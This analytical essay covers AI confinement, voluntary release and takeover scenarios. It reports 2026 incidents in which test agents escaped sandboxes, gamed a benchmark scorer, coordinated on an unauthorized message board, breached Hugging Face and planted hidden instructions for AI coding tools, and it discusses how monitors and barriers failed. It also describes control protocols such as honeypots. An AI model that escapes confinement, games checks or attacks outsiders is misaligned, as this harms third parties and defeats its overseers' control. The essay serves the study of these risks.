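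Anthropic responded by giving the AI more access. In the second phase it used newer models and added customer records, a proper web browser and a tool for collecting payment before placing an order. It opened shops in New York and London and appointed a second AI as "chief executive" to supervise the first. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The company gave much of the credit to a simple procedure that made Claude research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was appointed, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

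The AIs still made serious mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law banned such contracts. Claude also tried to hire an employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anybody, and offered $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. People caught both mistakes in time. Anthropic had also not given Claude a way to make payments by itself, so a person checked every purchase.

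The improvement fits the premise that access makes an AI more useful, but the newer models and better instructions presumably helped too, and Anthropic did not measure their effects separately. The project is weaker evidence about motive, because Anthropic wanted to learn something and was likely to lose only a little money at worst. But Anthropic's decision to continue after the first phase does show how an owner can respond to an AI that misuses its access, when the damage is small and the causes look fixable. After several months, Anthropic noticed that its staff had come to find an AI-run business in the office "surprisingly normal".

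### Robots and laboratories

There is less evidence about access to actuators than about the other kinds of access. In Project Vend, people did much of the physical work, delivering goods and stacking shelves at the AI's request. This is a harmless version of what happened with Alice, who carried out physical actions for an AI.

General models have also controlled equipment directly. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan experiments and write instructions for a liquid-handling robot. It carried out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon atoms. The system worked out the procedure, while people set up the equipment and moved some of the sample plates by hand. This human check existed partly because the hardware was limited. A laboratory with a better robot would not have needed anyone to move the plates.

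Anthropic's sample of tool calls contains a group in which agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Its average risk score of 4.8 out of 10 was among the highest in the sample, but its autonomy score was only 2.9, meaning that the agents mostly appeared to follow explicit instructions. The agents that traded cryptocurrency had much more autonomy and a risk score of 2.2. These two examples come from the extremes of the data and may both have been simulations, so they don't show that people generally give agents less freedom where a mistake could start a fire. The riskiest group, in which agents built hidden ways to steal passwords for software services, had an autonomy score of 8.0, though Anthropic believes that many of those cases were tests.

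### How far companies have gone

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among those from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organization was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. For smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously.

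Sotala had expected the opposite order, with established companies hesitating and startups going first. The survey is not conclusive, because most organizations with less than a billion dollars in revenue are not startups, and a single programmer produced OpenClaw. Still, large companies have hesitated less than he expected, perhaps partly because they started with tasks where a malfunction would not ruin them. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

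A company counts as "scaling" whether its agents sort helpdesk requests or approve payments, so the 40% measures how widely large firms use agents, not how much power the agents have. Although 80% of all respondents said that AI had made them more productive, only 37% said that it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Companies were therefore extending their use of agents without much proof that it was profitable. This is better evidence for Sotala's motive, the hope of profit or the fear of falling behind, than for the premise that giving AI access is already worth a great deal to its owners.

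### What early writers did not foresee

Chalmers and other early writers imagined a single team that would one day decide whether to open the box. Developers test their models before release, but they have usually gone on to sell a general-purpose model to the public. Millions of users and businesses then decide separately what to connect it to, so nobody has to make the single decision that the early writers imagined.

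In a later forum discussion, another writer told Sotala that nobody seemed to have predicted that companies would gradually roll out helpful AI tools for profit, connect them to the internet, and then find it hard to stop releasing new models by default. Sotala replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios, and pointed to his work from 2015 and 2018. But he acknowledged that his scenario did not include the culture of model release, because that culture depends on widely applicable pre-trained models, which he had not had in mind.

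Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. So the early examples of trading and war also pointed to the wrong industries, although banks and armies may use systems that Anthropic can't see. Unlike soldiers, programmers are in no danger from an enemy if they stop to approve a command. They gave up the approvals mainly because the prompts were tedious and they wanted to leave the agent working, which suggests that access can spread without much competitive pressure.

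### Two ways to read the record

On one reading, the prediction came true almost as soon as it could. People connected general models to the internet within weeks, and to email, bank accounts and laboratory equipment within a few years, without having to be tricked into it. When approving each step became a nuisance, users switched the approvals off, and a leading developer eventually stopped asking for them by default. A dangerous system sold alongside these models would have received the same access.

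The more cautious reading is that people granted this access to systems they judged safe enough, and so far they have mostly been right. Anthropic withheld the payment interface from its shopkeeper. OpenAI's first browser could only read. Hobbyists bought separate computers, and in 2026 developers restricted or held back some models they considered more dangerous. None of these people connected a system they believed might kill millions. A programmer who skips permission checks risks a few files, which is little evidence of how the same programmer would treat a risk to everybody.

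The cautious reading seems right about the motive premise, if it is meant to show that people would knowingly accept a catastrophe. The terrorist and the dying owner are still as hypothetical as they were in 2015. But the argument doesn't need them if somebody can release a dangerous system by mistake, and there is more reason to worry about that. Users granted access by habit, often without knowing what they had approved, and most developers published no safety results that would let anybody else check.

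OpenAI released GPT-4 without settling whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that OpenAI's technical report concluded only that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this, and called for further research. Häggström compares the release to the first nuclear test in 1945, which went ahead after physicists had concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but had also recommended more work on the question. Both conclusions turned out to be right.

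A judgement of "safe enough" also has to be right every time. Häggström considers someone who would tolerate a 2% risk of human extinction from AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given as his own limit for AI development as a whole. If developers instead applied that limit separately to each new model, and each carried a 2% risk independent of the others, the chance of avoiding extinction would fall below one half after 35 releases. Nobody knows the real risk for any model, and it was presumably far lower for those on sale so far. But a developer that considers only whether the next model is acceptable will overlook the cumulative risk.

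## What confinement still does, and the failures of 2026

A developer needs somewhere to test its next model before judging whether it is safe enough to sell. Most of the specialists who defended confinement had this use in mind. They intended confinement to end in a voluntary release, once people had learned enough about the AI.

### A box that people mean to open

Chalmers proposed removing the barriers in stages. The creators would first observe the system in many simulated environments. If they approved of it, they could allow limited communication, and only later connect it to real-world machinery and give it access to its own code. He thought the time to decide might come when the systems inside began to design others as intelligent as themselves. He saw that commercial or military competition might push developers to ignore such constraints, but he largely set that problem aside.

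Temporary confinement is easier to maintain than permanent confinement. Suppose a barrier has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. The chance that it fails within a century is about 63%, but for a two-month test it is under 0.2%. A two-month test also gives the owner less time to be tempted to open the box. The objection from voluntary release is therefore strongest against plans to confine a dangerous AI permanently. It still applies to temporary confinement, because the owner may not wait for the test results or may trust them too much.

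Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a true superintelligence. They also listed ways to use that time, taken from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. The AI's keepers could mix questions with known answers among the real ones to check whether it is trustworthy. They could give several different AIs the same problem and compare the answers, or leave a "honey-pot", something valuable that they have forbidden the AI to touch, and see whether it takes it. Any of these tests might expose a badly behaved AI, but an AI could also pass them all by recognizing that they are tests.

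A first line of defence needs others behind it, and a team with an elementary box may neglect them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that people might come to rely on a confined AGI so heavily that nobody could reset it. That seems a good reason to keep a system out of everyday use until testing is over.

### Sandboxes and restricted functions

Developers now use confinement at two points. The first is before release, when they test models in sandboxes. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that it measures a model's hacking ability without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. A test with the filters on would show only what they allow, and OpenAI needs to know what the model can do without them to decide how strong they should be.

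After release, a developer can keep the most dangerous functions from most users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

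OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. People who defend computer systems were to get access afterwards through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Because the other 8.5% got past the model, OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

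These restrictions confine users at least as much as they confine the AI. They also depend on settings, as Lampson said of confinement in general, and OpenAI can widen access whenever it chooses. To guard against Astra acting badly on its own, the company added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. The testers in Anthropic's study did this sort of review poorly, but they saw prompt after prompt for harmless commands. People may pay more attention to a prompt that appears only when a monitor has found something suspicious.

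Astra shows that an owner can give the public most of what a model offers while withholding the abilities it considers most dangerous. But the owner can withhold them only from its own customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities OpenAI's agents showed in July. If so, the restriction gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws before everyone else has similar tools.

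### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet got online and broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and passwords. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The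 Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its part on 21 July. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), but they wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board. noze's *The METR investigation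 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog post, cites the investigators' figures of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

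Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe AGI to break into computers because access helps with almost any goal. The July agents fit that prediction, though their goal was only a better mark. They did not have to be superintelligent or persuade a human gatekeeper. The only persuasion was between agents. One agent stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

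People also missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but staff discovered this only on 5 July, after the system stopped working. On 27 June, an alert led staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI repaired the internal system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July alert had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other. Nobody at OpenAI knowingly gave the agents internet access, so this was an escape, but the company kept running tests for about six weeks despite signs that confinement was failing.

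OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models responsible and locked away their weights, although six days later it found another version still in use. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, its staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

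### A mistake and a deliberate connection

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during security tests that it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

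The third case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose purpose is to make AI safer. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters.

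AISI counted 19 actions, in 10 of the 122 runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. They also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says the attempts failed and it knows of no harm to anyone. AISI is unsure how far the model in the most serious case understood that it was acting against real people.

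AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unwanted activity had begun three days earlier.

### Three ways of getting access

The agents in these cases did similar things to outsiders but got their access in different ways. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, while AISI knowingly gave its agents internet access, which makes this a voluntary release. AISI wanted to learn what the models could do, a motive that is not among the five on Sotala's list.

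Anthropic's case is harder to classify. If the company meant to isolate its models and left a connection open by mistake, it counts as an escape under the definitions. But the models may not have had to get past anything, and preventing an engineer's mistake requires a different remedy from containing a clever agent.

The OpenAI case shows that containment research is still useful despite the argument from voluntary release. Sotala assumes a perfect barrier to show that even this would not be enough. Real barriers are not perfect, and in July one failed against models far weaker than the superintelligence that Chalmers and Vinge had in mind. The failure also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Better containment would have protected the company, regardless of what OpenAI later decided to sell.

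The other two cases show the limits of better barriers, since a stronger sandbox does not help if its operator connects it to the internet, whether by accident or on purpose. The release argument was mostly about owners who want profit or trust their AI too much, but AISI had a respectable scientific reason to open the connection and presumably knew that the models could be dangerous.

These cases can't show how common each route is. They all came from tests of hacking ability with some or all of the usual safeguards off, where one would expect such failures. They also all came from organizations that had the staff to investigate and were willing to publish. If a hobbyist's agent had harmed a stranger in the same week, nobody would have written a technical report about it.

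OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the July incident. In a test it built afterwards, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for the tests that led to the incident. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it had improved the monitors with hindsight, so they are probably somewhat generous.

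Even so, they suggest that the models were more dangerous inside the sandbox than they would have been outside it. OpenAI had switched off its other protections because it trusted the sandbox, which left too much depending on one barrier. Sotala and Yampolskiy had feared that inexperienced teams with elementary precautions would feel a false sense of security, but OpenAI was one of the most experienced developers in the world and had tested its sandbox.

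### What stricter isolation would cost

Total isolation, which Lampson thought impractical in 1973, would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But many tests require an agent to install software as it works, and some require it to browse the web. OpenAI had tried to balance security against usefulness, based on the dangers it knew about at the time. An agent without its normal tools may also look less capable than it is, and the developer would then build weaker safeguards than the public version needs.

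OpenAI chose something short of that. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another system, which is roughly what Lampson's rule of transitivity required. It has also put independent controls around the sandbox and around the computers that host it, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. OpenAI says meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", because its staff had to check each kind of work separately before restarting it.

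Some of the other remedies required less effort. OpenAI could have stopped the test when its staff investigated the alert on 27 June. It could also have given the agents an acceptable way to give up on tasks they could not solve, and it has since begun to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification. Both measures reduce how often an agent tests the barrier, though neither would make it stronger.

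The stricter controls did not end the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Either way, the company again stopped work it badly wanted to continue, and this time it set no date for resuming.

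The most useful measure for Anthropic would probably have been to check before each test that the isolation was working. This should take little effort, and it would not make the test less useful, because the company had meant to isolate it anyway.

AISI could have prevented its incident by leaving the internet off, but then it would not have learned how the models behave with a live connection. It could also have kept the connection and required a person to approve every message to an outsider. The agents could then have sent malicious files only if that person approved them. But the test would have been much slower, and it would have measured agents under closer supervision than many users provide.

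Another option is a simulated internet with invented people and companies, a modern relative of Chalmers's virtual worlds. Nobody outside gets hurt if an agent attacks a target that does not exist. But a convincing simulation is expensive to build, and an agent that notices the pretence may behave differently from how it would in the real world. An agent that has met many invented people in tests may also treat a real person as invented, and AISI could not rule out something like this in its July case.

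Two later tests show how much depends on the design. OpenAI added honeypots to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, much as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which OpenAI called its most aligned model yet, never did.

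AISI then tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The two tests set different tasks, so both results may be accurate. But someone deciding which model to release from confinement would have chosen Astra after the first test and GPT-5.6 Sol after the second.

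## How release changed the case for AI catastrophe

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often object that too many things would have to go wrong in a row. Somebody would have to build a capable enough AI, and its goals would have to conflict with humanity's. It would then have to escape, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do all this before anybody noticed and stopped it. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five happening would be only about 3%.

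Sotala wrote his 2016 posts on AI risk to answer this objection. In his 2018 summary, he agrees with critics that very specific scenarios have "lots of burdensome details". But he thought that many of the steps could happen in more than one way. Logicians call an argument of the form "A or B or C would be enough" disjunctive, and someone who blocks A still has to deal with B and C.

Escape was one of the steps Sotala reconsidered. A dangerous AI has to be able to act in the world, but he pointed out that it could gain that ability without escaping. Its owner might release it, for any of the motives on his list, or it might stay confined while people act on everything it advises. In effect, he replaced "the AI escapes" with the broader step "the AI gains the power to act". AISI's agents gained that power in July 2026 without escaping, because AISI had connected them to the internet.

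The argument still depends on its other steps, which critics can dispute. But showing that escape is unlikely no longer defeats it, and a laboratory that prevents escape has dealt with only one of three problems.

### Ruling by advice

In the third route, the AI stays confined and keeps answering questions through the channel its keepers authorized, but people do whatever it recommends. This is neither an escape nor a voluntary release, because the AI never gets any access that confinement would deny it.

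Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate this with APACHE, an expert system that gave doctors medical advice. Friedman and Kahn suggested in 1992 that as doctors came to trust APACHE, they might begin to act on its recommendations automatically. A doctor who disagreed would find it harder and harder to challenge the program's authority, and eventually it might in effect dictate clinical decisions. This could happen even though APACHE was a narrow program that had no goals of its own, because the process depends only on the doctors' habits.

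Fear of blame makes such habits stronger. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter because using their own judgement would expose them to blame for mistakes. Following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. Sotala gives a business example in which an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

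An employee might be right to defer to the adviser even if their job were safe. Suppose the adviser is right about 99% of yes-or-no decisions, an experienced manager is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 11% of decisions, and the adviser will be right in about 92% of those disagreements. A manager who always gives way will do better than one who always insists. But the 99% comes from past decisions. If the adviser is misaligned and has had no reason to mislead anybody so far, its record is a poor guide to what it will recommend once it has a reason.

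An adviser can accomplish only what its users are able and willing to do. A program that hospitals always obeyed could kill patients but not take over a country. One of Sotala's scenarios therefore gives the adviser a much more powerful client, Google, which follows its strategy AI's recommendations and takes increasingly questionable actions until it is too powerful for society to stop. Hard-to-understand code written by the AI then quietly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

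Sotala classes this AI as "confined but effectively in control", which is debatable. Lampson's rule of transitivity would require the company to also confine any program the AI wrote, so running the AI's code on outside systems looks more like a voluntary release.

The step from advice to release can be very small. Sotala cites Wallach and Allen on military robots that locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust the robot completely, they are arguably already carrying out its orders. Giving the robot a gun would only remove the formality of a person pulling the trigger.

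An AI's ability to rule through advice matters most when its owner is cautious. A company that worries about liability may refuse to let an AI run anything but still ask it for recommendations, because a person then remains responsible for each decision. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on oracles, warns that people may become dependent on an oracle. The company could resist this by making managers write down their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. But this would slow every decision, and managers who were nearly always wrong would probably stop taking the exercise seriously.

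### The 2018 table

By 2018, Sotala had applied the same method to the rest of the story. His table of alternatives, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Part of the story | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How great an advantage the AI gains | Decisive or major |
| How capable it is when it stops cooperating | Anything from very low to very high |
| Where its capability comes from | Rapid growth of one AI; rapid growth of several together; a crucial capability; a gradual shift in power |
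| How it becomes able to act | Escape; voluntary release; confined but effectively in control |
| How many AIs there are | One or several |

Sotala's term "major strategic advantage" means enough superiority to cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as killing at least ten million people. An AI could have this advantage without being able to dominate the world.

The table lists three ways one AI could grow rapidly. It might find a large amount of spare computing power to run on, design faster hardware for itself, or improve its own software so that it becomes better at making the next improvement, a process called an intelligence explosion. An AI with a "crucial capability" may not need to grow rapidly. If it is good enough at biological warfare, for example, it could do enormous damage while being worse than people at most other things.

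The point at which an AI turns against people could also vary. Sotala notes that an AI has a reason to wait if it expects to become unbeatable. But if it thinks a rival AI will move first, it may act early, even with a poor chance of success.

Sotala combined entries from the table into four example scenarios. The "classic takeover" combines a decisive advantage, an intelligence explosion, an escape and a single AI. The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself, and eventually escapes to the internet. It then secretly gathers influence and resources until it is ready to strike. This closely resembles the chain of events that critics complained about.

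In the "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals start handing functions over to AIs because they profit from it. The first AIs are narrow, but upgrades make some of them generally intelligent, and they gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky but carry on because they have built so much around the AIs, which are profitable and "really good at giving us nice stuff".

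In the gradual takeover, the AIs don't hide, and none of them has to escape confinement or become vastly more intelligent overnight. Better confinement might prevent the classic takeover, but it would not prevent this one, because the owners would not be using it. Two of Sotala's four scenarios still involve escape, however.

### What a perfect barrier would prevent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of escaping, a 50% chance of being released by its owner, and a 20% chance of ruling by advice, and that these are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%, so the AI has a 68% chance of gaining the power to act in at least one way, compared with 20% if escape were the only route.

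This is a catastrophe only if the AI is dangerous, meaning both misaligned and capable of enormous harm. Suppose that the chance of this is 30%, whichever route the AI takes:

| Routes that people block | Chance that the AI gains the power to act | Chance that a dangerous AI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 20.4% |
| Escape | 60% | 18% |
| Release | 36% | 10.8% |
| Escape and release | 20% | 6% |

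A perfect barrier lowers the final figure only from about 20% to 18%. If escape were the only route, the same barrier would lower it from 6% to zero.

Adding routes does not make the AI any more likely to be misaligned or capable. Every route needs both conditions, so the total can't rise above 30% however many routes there are. Work on the shared conditions also lowers the risk from every route. If better alignment research halved the 30% to 15%, the total would fall to 10.2% with all three routes still open, slightly lower than if people had prevented every release.

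The routes are not independent, though, because careless owners probably have weaker barriers and also release their AIs sooner. In the extreme case, every AI that would escape is one that its owner would have released anyway, so a perfect barrier achieves nothing. If the routes never overlapped, the chance that the AI gains the power to act would be 90%, and a perfect barrier would lower it to 70%. The three percentages therefore don't determine how much a perfect barrier would help, which could be anywhere from zero to 20 percentage points.

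It is also too simple to assume that 30% of AIs are dangerous whichever way they get out. An AI that breaks out has already defied the people confining it, whereas owners mostly release AIs that have behaved well in tests. Suppose that 80% of AIs that escape are dangerous, but only 20% of those that owners release. The chance of a dangerous escape would then be 16%, and the chance of a dangerous release only 10%, even though release is more common. With the flat 30%, the figures were 6% and 15%. Someone using the argument from release can therefore show that a barrier is not enough and still underestimate how much it reduces the risk.

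### A fault tree and a list of premises

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, arranged the steps in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how something like a nuclear power plant could fail. An AND gate in the tree means that everything beneath it has to happen. Under an OR gate, any one thing is enough. At the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold:

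1. A self-improving AI can become a superintelligence.
2. People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

As the critics said, the catastrophe requires a series of steps, and preventing any one of them would prevent it. But some of these steps can happen in more than one way. Containment of a superintelligence can fail because the AI escapes or because its developers never contained it. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might not contain it because they can't, because they think containment wouldn't work, or because they want the AI to gain a decisive advantage.

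Barrett and Baum connect a different remedy to each of the two branches. Better confinement makes escape less likely, while review boards could require developers to use containment. This fits Sotala's argument that blocking one route leaves the others open. But the tree has no obvious place for an owner who contains an AI successfully and lets it out later. They mention gatekeepers only as people whom the AI might persuade or trick, and they count that as escape.

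They did not put probabilities on the tree because they considered many of the values too uncertain. Even the choice between an "or" gate and an "and" gate can matter a great deal. They first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence joins the two conditions with "and", which makes more sense, since an AI that never becomes a superintelligence doesn't need to be contained as one. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

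Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did put numbers on a chain. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
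| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

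Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This list does not include escape. Deployment is not a separate premise either, but the second, third and fourth premises all involve it. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence on the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. His definition therefore covers both voluntary release and ruling by advice. He treats a system that breaks out as "unintentional deployment", which might not fit his premises. He suggests adding perhaps one or two percentage points to his estimate for all the scenarios that do not fit.

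For Vinge and Chalmers, the central problem was an AI escaping against its keepers' wishes. Carlsmith thinks the key risk is that more and more people will want to deploy systems that have proved useful and seem to behave well. He compares these systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans, which scientists confine to a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment for solving problems. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, people would be under strong pressure to use them. Others would want their help to win an election or a war. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated at first, each new use might give them another opportunity to seize power.

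Deployment is a single stage in Carlsmith's chain, but many separate decisions could lead to it. He expects more actors to become able to make these decisions, which is also the reasoning behind the formula for many actors. His argument is therefore closer to Sotala's than their different formats make it look. In both, a dangerous system must gain influence and could do so in several ways.

### Losing influence without a takeover

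In some later accounts, no particular AI has to escape or even be responsible for the catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that the misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe. He cites a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose post *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control.

In Christiano's first scenario, AIs become much better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving what people want, such as less crime. Society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In the second, influence-seeking AIs spread through the economy because they do their jobs well. They might stop cooperating during a later crisis, when people depend on them too much to switch them off. In both scenarios, owners deploy the AIs voluntarily, so stronger confinement would not have helped.

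Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile AI. They expect existing trends and incentives to cause this. Companies replace workers and then managers with AIs, so the economy depends less on people. AI-generated material comes to shape culture. Governments rely on AIs to run the state, and citizens have less say in how it treats them. Each change makes it harder for people to resist the next, and eventually they can't reverse the process.

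In the example with three routes, an AI that gained the power to act was harmless unless it was dangerous in itself. Kulveit and colleagues remove this link from the original chain by describing a danger that could arise even if no AI had overtly hostile goals. If this danger had an independent 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the total in the example would rise from about 20% to about 28%. A perfect barrier would lower that only to about 26%.

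Voluntary release is also no longer a separate event in this account. When a bank replaces a loan officer with an AI, nobody thinks of the purchase as releasing the AI from confinement. Confinement could help if a law kept AIs out of certain jobs, but its purpose would be to preserve human influence rather than to contain a dangerous machine.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe many ways for one change to reinforce another, but hardly any way for people to notice and push back. He makes the same criticism of Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He cites the historian Roland's view that technology "opens the door" but people decide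 whether to go through it.

This seems a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. OpenAI's pauses after the 2026 incidents show that even a company with a lot to lose will sometimes stop. But Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the outcome as inevitable, since they call for regulation, international coordination and other major interventions. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less likely, though resistance might fail or take a dangerous form. He himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

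### The case for a fast takeover

Other writers think a fast takeover by a single system is still the main danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it.

The strongest reason to agree with them about priorities is that a fast takeover would leave people little time to respond. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, it could take over before gradual disempowerment had gone very far, and the resistance that Jedlička expects would come too late. Gradual disempowerment would give people many chances to change course. Someone could therefore think it more likely than a fast takeover and still worry more about the fast takeover.

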